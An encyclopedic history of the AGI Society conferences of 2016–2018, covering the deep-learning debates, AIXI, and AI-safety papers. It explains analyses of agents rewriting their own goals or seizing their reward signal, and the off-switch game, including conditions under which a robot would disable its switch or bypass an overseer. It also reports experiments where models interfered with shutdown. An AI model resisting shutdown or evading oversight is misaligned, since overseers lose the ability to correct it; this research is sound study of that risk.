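# The AGI Society conferences of 2016–2019: New York, Melbourne, Prague and Shenzhen

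## The conference series and the New York meeting of July 2016

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a machine able to handle the wide range of intellectual tasks that people can. The Artificial General Intelligence Society, a nonprofit, holds a yearly research conference on building such machines. It describes itself as a collection of independent researchers, theorists and developers, and its stated purposes are mostly the usual ones for a learned society, namely meetings, publications and publicity.

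The name "artificial general intelligence" marks a contrast with "narrow AI". Steunebrink, Wang and Goertzel (2016) give the insiders' history in *Artificial General Intelligence*, the proceedings of that year's conference. In their account, AI began with a summer project at Dartmouth in 1956 that aimed to replicate intelligence in machines. The task proved immensely hard, researchers drifted into sub-fields that make useful tools for particular problems, and few people kept at the original goal. The new name and the conference series were an attempt to draw researchers back to it. In *What Should AGI Learn From AI & CogSci?*, Wang, Steunebrink and Thórisson extend the same complaint to cognitive science.

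The numbered AGI conferences began in 2008, after a workshop in 2006, and the New York meeting of 2016 (AGI-16) was the ninth. Springer published the reviewed papers from this meeting and the next three in its series Lecture Notes in Artificial Intelligence.

People at these meetings agreed on the goal but on little else. Some build cognitive architectures, which are designs for a whole mind with parts for memory, reasoning, learning and action. Ben Goertzel's OpenCog combines several methods that work together on a shared graph of knowledge. Pei Wang's reasoning system NARS is built on the assumption that a mind never has enough knowledge or time and must still organise itself from experience. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal general agent, which no computer can calculate exactly. Another approach is deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers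 of simple units whose connection strengths come from data.

The series had featured deep learning before 2016. Yoshua Bengio gave a keynote on "Deep Learning for AI" in 2014 (AGI Conference, *Keynotes*), and Jürgen Schmidhuber spoke in 2015 on "The Deep Learning RNNaissance", a pun on recurrent neural networks, or RNNs (AGI-15, *The Eighth Conference on Artificial General Intelligence*). By 2016 the open question was how much of the problem of general intelligence deep learning would solve.

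### Four meetings under one roof

AGI-16 ran from 16 to 19 July at The New School, a university in Manhattan, as part of the Joint Multi-Conference on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence (HLAI). The other three meetings were BICA, on biologically inspired cognitive architectures; NeSy, on combining neural networks with symbolic reasoning; and AIC, a workshop series on AI and cognition (HLAI 2016 website, 2016). In *Last call for papers*, Hutter (2016) billed HLAI as the first multi-conference on human-level AI.

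The organisers said they joined up because it was sixty years since Dartmouth and, more practically, because IJCAI, the large international conference of the mainstream field, met in New York the week before. The organisers of HLAI 2016 also hoped to bridge "social and conceptual gaps" between communities that shared a goal. Goertzel, who chaired AGI-16, said in an announcement that a broader community than ever took human-level AI seriously.

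The conferences were loosely joined. Participants registered through their own conference and met those from the others at the keynotes, a doctoral consortium, and a reception with posters and demonstrations. According to the HLAI 2016 schedule, the AGI tutorials took up the first day and two AGI workshops the second. The reviewed AGI papers filled the last two days, at the same time as BICA's.

Authors submitted 67 papers, and three members of the programme committee read each one. According to Steunebrink and colleagues, the committee accepted 24 full papers and two short ones as talks (39 per cent of submissions) and another ten as posters, bringing the total accepted to a little over half.

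The four keynote speakers addressed all the member conferences together. HLAI 2016's list includes a title only for the talk by Stephen Grossberg of Boston University, who has modelled the brain mathematically for decades. He spoke on "the hard problem of consciousness", and his title also gave his thesis that different kinds of resonance in the brain support different kinds of conscious experience. The other speakers included John Laird of the University of Michigan, known for Soar, one of the oldest cognitive architectures, and David Aha of the Naval Research Laboratory.

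The talk by Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University who also ran the start-up Geometric Intelligence, is less well documented and is known through a later speaker who had agreed with him. He seems to have asked for benchmarks that test a machine on tasks it has not seen before. Two years later, in *Deep Learning*, Marcus (2018) set out ten concerns about the method and argued that general intelligence would need other techniques alongside it. The paper clearly takes a similar position to the 2016 talk, but the talk may not have included all of its arguments.

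### The workshop on deep neural networks

Marcus finished at 10:00 on Sunday morning. According to BICA 2016's *Program for Sunday, July 17th* (2016), the AGI workshop "Can Deep Neural Networks Solve the Problems of Artificial General Intelligence?" began at 10:30. The record of two of its talks is a listener's rough transcript, garbled in places, so the arguments are more reliable than the exact wording.

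Brandon Rohrer, then at Microsoft, argued the case against in *Deep neural networks can't make AGI*. Rohrer said the aim was to start an inflammatory conversation, but the talk was careful. Rohrer first granted that deep networks find patterns, meaning weighted combinations of inputs, and that they can get from raw pixels or sound to something like symbols. Rohrer also granted that they can classify, estimate values, group similar things and choose actions. Rohrer then compared them with what a person can do, judged only from outside, and found four gaps.

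The first was switching context. Existing systems mapped one set of inputs to one action, which people do not seem to do. Rohrer suggested that a self-driving car trained in the United States would probably need more than a five-minute lesson to drive in Britain.

The second weakness was planning. Networks had learned to play Atari video games from the screen, and they "blew humans out of the water" in games where the current picture was enough to choose the next move. They were awful at games that required a series of actions before any reward. Rohrer anticipated the counterexample of Go, where a program built on deep networks had beaten a world champion that spring. The planning in that program came from tree search, a conventional method that explores possible sequences of moves, while the networks did other work.

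Rohrer's third gap, generalisation, is the most technical. The image networks of the time could recognise a pattern anywhere in a picture because their design assumes that neighbouring inputs are related. They could not group things whose pixels differ but which are alike in some other way. The assumption also fails for data without that layout. For example, a robot with cameras, range sensors and microphones produces signals that nobody can arrange in a grid where nearness means similarity.

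Rohrer turned last to adaptation, taking up Marcus's point from that morning. A proper test would give a machine a completely new task, or change the world in some basic way halfway through. Rohrer also proposed having a person and a computer each play ten games of chess, then play each other. This match would compare how much each had learned from the same experience, whereas the usual contest compares only their final skill.

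Leslie Smith of the University of Stirling read the other speakers' abstracts and, because they all seemed to be on one side, decided to take the other. In *Deep neural networks*, Smith (2016) conceded that the standard networks of the day would not solve AGI. Smith thought they were not very different from the layered networks of the 1990s, apart from faster computers and a few tricks that made them trainable. But Smith argued that the term "deep neural network" does not require information to flow one way, the units to be crude, or the network to be narrow.

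Smith argued that an intelligent system also needs recurrence, connections that loop back and carry the recent past forward, because it acts in a world that changes from moment to moment. Real neurons are far more complicated than a weighted sum. Some release chemicals that diffuse and alter the behaviour of whole neighbourhoods, and Smith left open which of these complications matter for intelligence. Smith also suggested that width might matter as well as depth. In reservoir networks, a few inputs spread out over a large, randomly connected pool of units, and a simple final layer reads off the answer. The cerebellum, which handles the fine timing of movement, may do something similar with its enormous number of granule cells. Smith also answered the complaint, which Goertzel had made at the previous year's conference, that image networks were brittle. The brain's cortex receives signals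 that earlier layers of neurons have already processed heavily, while an artificial network gets raw pixels.

Smith concluded that human brains are deep neural networks in this wider sense, so deep neural networks are the only route to general intelligence. The conclusion follows, but defining the networks widely enough to include the brain makes it nearly true by definition, and engineers can no longer use it to judge whether the networks they can actually train will achieve general intelligence. Rohrer and Smith hardly disagreed about the networks of 2016.

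Cosmo Harrigan's talk, *Deep learning for AGI* (Harrigan, 2016), bears most on what happened next. It briefly surveyed about two years of papers, several of which addressed the gaps Rohrer had described. One system set its own intermediate goals and did well on a game with long-delayed rewards, the kind of game at which the original Atari network had failed. This directly addressed part of the planning problem. The neural Turing machine joined a network to a memory it could read from and write to, and learned simple procedures such as sorting. Another network, the neural programmer-interpreter, learned to represent and run small programs. Harrigan reported that it reached perfect accuracy after eight training examples, while a standard network needed far more. The talk also covered one-shot learning, in which a system has to recognise a new category from a single example, and reinforcement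 learning (learning by trial and error which actions bring the most reward) that could reuse successful episodes from memory.

Harrigan expected researchers to develop hybrids by building cognitive architectures out of deep-learning components, adding planning and reasoning, and putting more structure into the networks or having them learn it from earlier tasks. Harrigan said future networks would look very different from those of the time.

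### How the arguments have fared

Planning has advanced the most of Rohrer's four gaps. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) opens with some recent achievements of large language models, which are deep networks trained mainly on text. These include gold-medal results at the world finals of the leading university programming contest and formally verified progress on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Such work can't be done just by reacting to the current screen. But Rohrer wrote that no general way to plan existed "using only deep neural networks", and that small qualification still matters. Today's models plan largely by writing out intermediate steps, often with outside tools to check them, and whether that counts as the network alone is a matter of taste.

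Context switching has mostly followed the same pattern. A language model moves from translation to debugging when the user asks, without retraining. It still maps inputs to outputs, but the request is now part of the input, and this is enough for a great deal of switching. Rohrer's own example has not yet been cleanly tested. Self-driving taxis already operate in many American cities, as Associated Press' *Robotaxi service debuts on London's busy streets* (2026) notes, and London got its first public service in September 2026. But the London service uses technology from Wayve, a British company, and Hürriyet Daily News' *Uber, Wayve launch London’s first robotaxi service* reports that it started with authorisation for 15 vehicles, each with a safety driver at the wheel. A London service from the American company Waymo would be a better test. AFP's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London*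 (2026) reports that Waymo was competing with Wayve to open there.

Rohrer thought that deep networks were good at images and poor at nearly everything without an image's layout. Language models have since disproved the second part by doing well on text and program code, which have no such layout. Mistakes on easy questions now mostly involve images. Kelly and colleagues wrote 544 questions that most people find simple, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them, and gave them to 18 models. The best five got 96 to 98 per cent right on a single try. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with visual perception than with text.

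That failure rate is weak evidence about easy questions in general, because the test kept only starting questions that at least one of five models had already got wrong. The weakness also does not extend to every visual task. *FlowBench* (2026) has questions about where objects are after something in a scene has moved. On questions of relative position, such as which object is closer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 94.2 per cent and people 87.2; on questions with a distance threshold the gap was wider, at 85.6 against 71.3. People tended to answer as though nothing had moved. Models and people answered different subsets of the questions, so the comparison is only indicative, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple claim that networks cannot see.

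Adaptation is the gap that most clearly remains. The ARC Prize Foundation's *A North Star for AGI* describes a programme close to what Rohrer and Marcus wanted, with tests of how efficiently a system handles unfamiliar problems, and holds that some tasks simple for people remain difficult for the most advanced AI. It is a mission statement from an organisation whose purpose is to measure this gap, and it gives no scores. Kelly and colleagues' figures are narrower in scope but more solid. The average for the best five models fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question, although each model could solve at least one version of every question within a few tries. The models had the ability but did not reliably apply it to slightly altered questions, which is a milder failing than the one Rohrer described.

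Of the other two speakers, Smith was right that networks would have to deal with sequences in time, but the richer neurons have not been needed so far. Current language models use enormous numbers of very simple units. Harrigan's hybrids have partly arrived. Networks now often work inside agent harnesses, software that gives them tools and lets them act, though Kelly's team deliberately left these out to measure the model by itself. The network still does most of the reasoning in such a system, whereas Harrigan seems to have had in mind a cognitive architecture in which it would be one component among equals.

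### Evaluation, and a count of the papers

The workshop that Sunday afternoon, "Environments and Evaluation for AGI", addressed the question of measurement that Marcus and Rohrer had raised. According to the Icelandic Institute for Intelligent Machines (IIIM, 2016), its director, Kristinn Thórisson, co-organised the workshop, and Julian Togelius, who works on AI and games, was the invited presenter. A paper Thórisson wrote with Jordi Bieger and others for the main conference explains his thinking more clearly. They argue that an aeronautical engineer can vary the wind speed and see what happens to the aeroplane, but AI researchers cannot vary tasks in the same way because nobody has a theory of how tasks differ or what makes one harder than another. Scores at a board game and at answering questions therefore cannot be compared. The paper outlines such a theory for physical tasks.

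For 2016 and the following years, this report counts a paper as deep learning if its main method or subject is a deep neural network, and as safety or ethics if its main subject is the safety, control or morality of AI. Going by the abstracts, one of the 36 papers in *Artificial General Intelligence* (2016) is clearly a deep-learning paper. It is by András Lőrincz and colleagues, and it describes learning a compact map of space from what an agent sees as it moves about. It was probably a poster, since it appears among the last ten papers in the volume. Its numerical example worked well with a shallow network.

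Two more papers are borderline. Paul Rosenbloom and colleagues extended their cognitive architecture Sigma to neural networks, though not yet to networks that learn, and Lyle Long described software for simulating biologically detailed neurons on very large computers. Counting both brings the total to only three, while four papers are about NARS alone. In one of those four, Wang and Xiang Li argue that the kind of learning NARS does is more fundamental than machine learning in the usual sense of fitting functions to data. Two papers are about OpenCog. In one, Goertzel and colleagues gave each piece of knowledge a changing importance value and let the reasoning system concentrate on the important pieces. On a very simple logical problem, the system reached useful conclusions in many fewer steps.

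The organisers had included deep learning in a workshop title and in the keynote programme in two earlier years, but either almost nobody submitted papers on it or almost none were accepted. Most researchers with strong deep-learning results probably sent them to the larger machine-learning conferences.

Safety was better represented. Three papers are clearly on the subject. The two that open the volume deal with agents that can rewrite their own goals and agents that seize control of their own reward signal, and another deals with how to contain an AGI during testing. Three more arguably count, on death in AIXI-like agents, systems that improve themselves, and how to measure consciousness in a machine. The programme committee included Benya Fallenstein and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation devoted to AI safety. The interest was not new, as the AGI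 Conference's *Schedule* for 2011 includes a workshop session on the ethics of advanced AGI.

### The Future of Mind symposium

The Future of Mind, a one-day symposium that discussed ethics more loosely, was an adjunct event outside the conference's reviewed programme. GarysGuide (2016), an events listing, announced it for immediately after the conference, as a collaboration between the New School's Center for Transformative Media and Humanity+, a group that favours using technology to extend human abilities. Goertzel and Ed Keller of The New School moderated. Few of the guests also took part in the conference. The Center for Transformative Media's programme, *Future of Mind* (2016), lists Harrigan on a panel about the future of the individual with the novelist Peter Watts, and the AI researcher Bill Hibbard on one about the "emerging global brain" with the philosopher Nick Land. It lists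 another philosopher, Reza Negarestani, as an unconfirmed panellist for a session on the "general intellect", a phrase from Karl Marx.

Dambrot (2016), in *One day, many ideas*, reports a dispute over one design question, whether an AGI should have emotions. Amy Li, the founder of a company that uses dance in rehabilitation, thought it should, because it would then understand people better. Goertzel doubted that anyone would want human-like emotions in an AGI, and Natasha Vita-More, who chaired Humanity+, saw no benefit in a machine capable of anger or jealousy. In the reviewed programme, Wang, Max Talanov and Patrick Hammer had just argued that emotion is necessary in any system that must work with too little knowledge and too few resources. They meant a working part of NARS rather than feelings like jealousy, so the participants may all have been right.

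## The Melbourne meeting of 2017 and the mathematics of safe agents

The 2017 conference (AGI-17) met in Melbourne from 15 to 18 August, this time without partner conferences. Its website advertised the dates as just before IJCAI. It was smaller than the New York meeting. Authors submitted 35 papers, about half as many as in 2016, and the 2017 volume of *Artificial General Intelligence* contains 24 regular papers and one short one. The acceptance rate was 71 per cent, well above the previous year's.

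The AGI Conference's final keynote list has four speakers. Christian Calude of Auckland University spoke about incomputability, the existence of problems that no computer can solve. He asked whether this long-standing argument against AI still made sense when machines were driving cars and mastering Go. Peter Cheeseman of Revolutionary Machines spoke about AI that repeatedly improves itself, and Elkhonon Goldberg of the NYU School of Medicine about what the brain suggests for the design of AI. Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University reported advances in "universal artificial intelligence", the theory built around AIXI. A call for papers that Karin (2017) forwarded in April had also listed Dileep George of the company Vicarious, who is not on the final list.

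### AIXI

Hutter's slides for a talk the year before, *Unifying Foundations of Intelligent Agents* (Hutter, 2016), set out the theory. In each cycle, an agent takes an action, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It tries to collect as much reward as possible over its lifetime.

AIXI starts without a model of its world, so it considers every world that a computer program could simulate. It drops the programs that conflict with its observations so far and gives each of the rest a weight of 2 to the power of minus the program's length in bits. A ten-bit program therefore counts eight times as much as a thirteen-bit one. This weighting is a numerical form of Ockham's razor, the preference for simple explanations, but AIXI still keeps every explanation that fits the evidence. It uses the weighted programs together to predict what each action would lead to.

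AIXI chooses an action by working backwards from the last cycle of its lifetime. For each situation it might be in at that point, it finds the action with the highest expected reward. It takes those choices as given when it works out the best actions for the previous cycle, and so on back to the present.

No computer can do this, because there are infinitely many programs to check and some of them run forever without producing their next output. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no general procedure can tell which ones. AIXI would therefore need infinite computing power and a halting oracle, Heinisch writes in *Universal agents and utility functions*. A halting oracle is an imaginary device that can tell whether any given program will run forever. Hutter agrees that AIXI has to be approximated in practice. One approximation, given no information about its tasks in advance, learned to play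 noughts and crosses, a simple form of poker and a version of Pac-Man.

Hutter calls AIXI the most intelligent agent possible, which is true by his own measure of intelligence. The measure adds up an agent's expected reward across all computable environments, giving simpler ones more weight. AIXI is defined as the agent with the highest total, so the strength of the claim depends on how well that total measures intelligence.

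Later work has connected the predictive half of the theory with deep learning. Hutter, whom AIML (2025) describes as a senior researcher at DeepMind, co-wrote a 2024 paper on language models as compressors. A good predictor can always serve as a good compressor, because predictable data needs fewer bits. According to the abstract in Hutter's publication list, *BibTeX of Marcus Hutter*, a language model trained mainly on text compressed patches of photographs to 43.4 per cent of their size, compared with 58.5 per cent for the image format PNG. This deep network achieved a modest version of the general-purpose prediction that AIXI idealises.

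An agent that seeks only reward is also an obvious hazard. Hutter conceded in his 2016 slides that any super-intelligent robot could manipulate or threaten its teacher to get more reward. His group in Canberra used the AIXI framework to study such problems, and its papers at the 2016 and 2017 conferences are best read together.

### Would an agent rewrite its own goals?

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) considers a machine that can edit its own code. A shorter version opens the AGI-16 volume. Steve Omohundro had argued in 2008 that an intelligent system would protect its goals, because it is more likely to achieve them if its future self still pursues them. Everitt and colleagues stated this argument mathematically and found that it holds for only some kinds of agent.

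Their example is an agent that plays chess through a text interface. Its utility function, the rule that scores outcomes and so defines the agent's goal, rewards winning. Because of a bug in the interface, the agent can type a certain command to replace this function with one that gives every outcome the maximum score.

Whether the agent types the command depends on which function it uses to score the future. A "hedonistic" agent, as the paper calls it, scores each future moment with the function it will have by then. Everitt and colleagues prove that such an agent does best by switching to the function that always gives a perfect score. Afterwards it can play any move. In the worst case it cares only about surviving to keep getting that score, and could be hard to stop.

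A realistic agent scores the future with its present utility function and also predicts how its altered self would behave. An altered self that is happy with every position would play bad chess, which scores poorly by the present function, so the agent leaves its goals alone. The proof starts with an agent that is acting as well as possible by its original function. Because the agent gives every observation some probability, a replacement policy that would act worse after even one possible observation lowers its expected score, and the agent will not choose it. The same reasoning applies at the next step. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code with the same behaviour.

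Using the present function is not enough by itself. The paper also describes an ignorant agent, which uses that function but assumes that changing its own code will not change how it acts. It is therefore indifferent to changing itself and could wreck itself by accident.

The theorem assumes perfect rationality and an agent that knows what its modifications will do. *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify* (Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak, 2020) showed that the option to self-modify is no longer harmless when rationality is limited, as it will be in any real machine. The theorem also leaves the agent free to tamper with the chess program so that it reports false wins. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016), a companion paper at AGI-16, addressed that problem with an agent that treats reward as evidence about what people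 value. The agent may take only actions after which it expects rewards that match its beliefs about those values, so it has no incentive to fake the evidence.

A more awkward problem is that the realistic agent protects its goals from everyone. If its designers try to correct a badly written utility function, the agent will resist them, as Everitt and colleagues acknowledge. The group's AGI-17 paper took up this problem.

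### The off-switch game

The paper builds on a model from the University of California, Berkeley. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) worried that a machine with almost any objective has a reason to avoid being switched off, since it cannot achieve the objective afterwards. They proposed making the machine unsure of its objective. The published version (2017) is in the proceedings of the IJCAI conference that followed AGI-17.

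In the game, a robot tries to do what is best for a human but does not know exactly what that is. It is considering an action and has three options. It can act without consulting the human, which in effect disables the off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth zero. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human, who knows what the action is worth, to allow it or switch the robot off.

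In an invented example, the robot gives the action a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 and a 0.4 probability of being worth −10. Going ahead is worth 6 − 4 = 2 on average. The robot should defer instead, because a faultless human would allow the action only when it is good, which makes deferring worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this in general. If the human always chooses correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The human's decision gives the robot extra information, which cannot hurt an agent that uses it properly. A robot that is certain of the action's value learns nothing from the human's decision, so it will defer only if the human makes no mistakes.

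People make mistakes, so a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery should not give the child an off switch. Suppose the human in the earlier example chooses wrongly with probability *p*. The robot gains 10 when the human allows a good action and loses 10 when the human allows a bad one. Deferring is then worth 6(1 − *p*) − 4*p*, or 6 − 10*p*, which is better than going ahead only when *p* is below 0.4. Above that, the robot does better, by its own estimate of the human's interests, to disable the switch.

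The Berkeley paper's analysis of mistakes assumed that the robot's beliefs followed a bell curve and that the human's mistakes became rarer, by a particular formula, as the stakes rose. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) removed both assumptions in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They represented a fallible human as a perfectly rational player who sometimes has the right utility function and sometimes its exact opposite. Because the human has only two choices, a mistake is the same as choosing by the opposite function, so this representation covers every kind of error.

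Their main theorem is that the robot's best move depends on just five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's chance of choosing correctly in each of the two cases. The value of deferring is the gains minus the losses that the human lets through. The preprint's formula for the losses has the wrong probability, though the proof has the right one. The corollary that compares going ahead with deferring also contains a slip, and read literally it would mean that going ahead is never better. The correct rule is that the robot should go ahead when the good it expects the human to block outweighs the harm it expects the human to prevent.

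Separate error rates for good and bad actions matter because an overseer who is too cautious can give the robot a reason to disable the switch, while a careless one does not. In the same example, suppose a lax human allows every good action and also lets some bad ones through. Deferring to this human is never worse than going ahead, even if the human approves everything. Now suppose a nervous human stops every bad action but also blocks some good ones. If this human blocks more than two-thirds of the good actions, the robot prefers to disable the switch.

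The theorem fully answers a narrow question. It assumes that the game lasts one round, that the robot loses nothing by asking, and that the robot wants what is best for the human. It also takes the robot's estimates of the human's reliability as given, so a robot that wrongly thinks people are foolish would follow the theorem and disable its switch. The theorem does not explain how to build a machine with the right goal.

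### What later work found

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, dropped the assumption that the human knows everything relevant. In their example, an AI system must delete some files. The human knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows whether the deletion code is old or new. All four combinations are equally likely. Old code is worth +3 on version 1.0 and −1 on version 2.0, where it fails harmlessly. New code is worth +5 on version 2.0 but −5 on version 1.0, where it crashes the computer.

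If the AI always asks, the human's best response is to allow the code only on version 2.0, and the average result is 1. If the AI instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 1.75. So a well-meaning AI may bypass a perfectly rational human simply because each knows something the other does not.

An AI can always safely defer to someone who knows everything it knows. When the human knows less than that, the obvious remedies of giving the human more information or the AI less can make the AI defer less often. This seems to me the most serious objection to the original result, because an advanced system will usually know things that its overseer does not.

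Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, objected that an AI agent might not value learning, or might doubt that the human's response will reveal the human's real preferences. In the worked example, that doubt would have much the same effect as a larger *p*. Other recent papers stay closer to the 2017 model. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) also reduces the human's fallibility to a probability of acting rationally. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that a robot without uncertainty will disable its off switch when the human is fallible.

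Some researchers now prefer to write deference into the goals directly. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts Garber's game and gives a small set of utility functions that guarantee corrigibility, meaning the agent lets people correct it or turn it off. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses making shutdown the AI's main goal. Wängberg and colleagues had listed this as a possible approach, citing an AGI-16 paper on death and suicide in AIXI-like agents. Conitzer points out that such an AI must not achieve its goal by blowing up the world, or build other powerful systems to make sure it stays off.

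Researchers can now test how models respond to shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) cites experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which some leading models interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. This fits the original worry about machines with an objective to complete. The experiments did not test the proposed remedy, because nobody had built those models to play the off-switch game.

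### Safety on the Melbourne programme

Wängberg's paper was part of the session "Safety and Philosophy". The schedule allotted each speaker 15 minutes, followed by a half-hour joint discussion. Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki presented experiments in artificial morality that draw on what people write on the web. Nadisha-Marie Aliman, who returned with more safety work in 2019, spoke on "malevolent cyborgization". Marcus Abundis spoke on modelling information and intelligence. Hutter gave a talk on the future of AI and society.

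Tom Everitt, who had co-written all three of the Canberra papers and co-chaired the programme committee, also gave an invited talk, "AI Safety and Understanding", at a workshop called "Understanding Understanding". The organisers, David Kremelberg, Kristinn Thórisson, Pei Wang and Bas Steunebrink, complained in their call that AI researchers mostly used "understanding" to mean processing language and images. They were more interested in how people judge their own competence. For example, most people without training would turn down an offer to climb Everest, and could explain why. A robot in the off-switch game needs a similar ability, because it has to estimate its own uncertainty before deciding whether to ask.

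Judging by titles, under the same rules as for 2016, three papers are clearly about safety or ethics: those by Wängberg and colleagues, Rzepka and Araki, and Aliman. Gary Lea's poster on public policy for AGI is arguably a fourth. Two papers are clearly about deep learning. Alexey Potapov and Sergey Rodionov used a deep network to combine candidate solutions in a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on evolution, and Ahmad Arinaldi and Mohamad Ivan Fanany used a deep network to generate short videos of people. David Rawlinson and Gideon Kowadlo's paper on what neuroscience can offer machine learning is borderline. The schedule lists 26 papers and the book has 25, so any of these totals could be one too high.

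Therefore, deep learning again had only a small place in the programme. Potapov, the other programme chair, also gave a tutorial on how deep learning, cognitive architectures and universal AI could contribute to each other, which suggests that the organisers were more interested in deep learning than the people who submitted papers were.

### The public panel

Cheeseman, Hutter, Goertzel and the AI researcher Joscha Bach also appeared on a public panel about ethics, safety, industry and governance. Ford, in *AI in Society*, describes the panel as part of an event held alongside the conference. The positions below come from the speakers' own short summaries in *Synopsis* (Cheeseman, Bach and colleagues), which show what each planned to argue, not how the discussion went.

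Cheeseman was by far the most worried, believing that AGI was probably only a few decades away and that its implications for human survival were "dire". Cheeseman saw the absence of aliens as one sign of the danger. The galaxy probably has billions of planets with life, so some species should have become intelligent, and perhaps they built AGIs that destroyed them. This evidence is weak because, as Cheeseman admitted, there are many other explanations. An AGI that had destroyed its makers should also be at least as visible as they were.

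Cheeseman's better argument was about ownership. Cheeseman thought it might be possible to make an AGI benevolent, mainly by interacting with it as it develops, but that this would not address the main risk. Building an AGI would be expensive, and whoever paid for it would want to recover the money and gain a dominant position. Rivals would find that intolerable and build or steal their own. Once hostile organisations had competing AGIs, "the game is up". The off-switch game doesn't model this risk, because it has only one robot and one human, whose interests are the only ones that count. A robot that defers perfectly to its owner could make Cheeseman's problem worse. In the summary, Cheeseman also calls an AGI unstoppable once created, which seems hard to reconcile with the idea that its owner could exploit it.

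Bach argued that people should think seriously about no longer being the most intelligent beings on the planet, even though nobody yet knew how to build a machine that would surpass them. Existing AI was already enough to change labour markets, warfare and government irrevocably, but Bach did not consider this a reason to ignore the long-term problem. Bach saw no obvious reason why engineers could not reproduce the principles of the brain, and thought many of the open questions were known and solvable. Bach also thought the narrow systems of the time were unlikely to scale neatly into general problem-solvers, a forecast that looks weaker now that larger deep networks can do many different tasks.

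Hutter expected super-intelligent systems to change society more in a couple of decades than the industrial revolution had in 200 years, affecting everything from employment to the value of life. The summary mentions warfare and ethics but does not predict disaster, although the group he led was proving theorems about agents that disable their off switches.

Goertzel's title was "AGI Will Obsolete Human Life As We Know It -- Thank Goodness", and the summary under it contained only the promise of "a surprise". He evidently expected as great an upheaval as Cheeseman did, and welcomed it.

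## The Prague meeting of 2018 and its public debate on AI risk

AGI-18 met in Prague from 22 to 25 August 2018 as part of the second HLAI, where it rejoined BICA and NeSy, its partners from New York. The programme now included talks for the general public. The local host was GoodAI, a Prague company that works on general AI. Its founder, Marek Rosa, funded the company with money from his successful video games.

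GoodAI's *HLAI Conference* reports over 500 attendees and more than 40 expert speakers. These are the host's own figures for the whole event, including public talks. For AGI-18 alone, the 2018 volume of *Artificial General Intelligence* reports 52 submissions, of which the committee accepted 19 (37 per cent) as talks and ten as posters. By these counts, AGI-18 was bigger than the Melbourne meeting and smaller than the New York one.

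In their preface, the editors suggested that 2018 might be the year AGI became mainstream. Their evidence included an online course at MIT, a television segment and the citizenship of Sophia, a humanoid robot. Some of this was publicity for the employers of Goertzel, one of the editors. He was chief scientist at Hanson Robotics, which made Sophia. He also ran SingularityNET, a company mentioned in the preface that combined AGI with blockchain. Both companies sponsored the conference.

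### The keynotes

Seven keynote speakers addressed all three conferences: Goertzel, Tomas Mikolov of Facebook AI Research, Paul Smolensky of Microsoft, Dileep George of Vicarious, Thomas Parr of University College London, Vladimir Red'ko of the Russian Academy of Sciences, and Hava Siegelmann of DARPA, the American military's research agency. Josef Urban, who works on software that proves theorems, gave an extra keynote for AGI on "the semantic AI paradise of computer-understandable math and science". The title plays on David Hilbert's promise that nobody would drive mathematicians out of the paradise Georg Cantor had created with his theory of infinite sets.

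Goertzel spoke first. According to the World Economic Forum's *This is when experts think we'll develop AI as smart as humans*, he held at the conference that AGI needs no fundamentally new algorithms. In his view, researchers already had the core ones and needed to connect them differently, which is also the idea behind OpenCog.

A viewer's notes, *Summary of Dileep George's Keynote Speech*, give a fuller record of the talk. George compared the neural networks of the time to the "old brain", which recognises patterns and reacts to them. A frog will go for ants on a screen because its brain has no model of what is there. Such circuits need a great deal of training, which evolution supplied, and they generalise poorly. George argued that the neocortex, the newer part that wraps around the old brain, is structured differently, not just larger, and learns a causal model of the world from few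 examples. If one man hammers a nail into a wall and another hammers one into the floor, a person can use such a model to work out which nail is horizontal.

George presented two systems built on this idea. The first, for vision, is a generative model. It represents how objects produce an image, so it can reason from objects to image and from image to objects. It treats outlines and surfaces separately and can tell overlapping objects apart. The second, the Schema Network, represents a scene as objects that act on each other. George said it generalised better than deep reinforcement learning that worked from pixels. Asked about capsule networks, a rival design by Geoffrey Hinton, George said they needed far more data. Moving from one object per scene to two had raised the number of training examples from 60,000 to a million.

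The viewer doubted that the vision system's success at reading CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors, would carry over to the wider world, because CAPTCHAs use a fixed set of characters and the world has no fixed set of objects. The viewer also suspected that learning from few examples might matter less than George thought. That suspicion has held up well, since today's language models train on enormous amounts of text and handle a much wider range of tasks than the networks George was criticising.

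### Deep learning in the reviewed papers

The last session of AGI talks had deep learning in its title and included both of the year's clear deep-learning papers. One of them, *Semantic Image Retrieval by Uniting Deep Neural Networks and Cognitive Architectures* (Potapov, Zhdanov and colleagues, 2018), was an attempt to search video by meaning. The team explained that deep networks had become very good at detecting objects, but that no deep-learning system could yet carry out a search query about them. They therefore used a network called YOLOv2 to find and classify the objects in each frame, and OpenCog to retrieve the frames that matched a query for certain classes in a certain arrangement, such as a dog to the left of a car.

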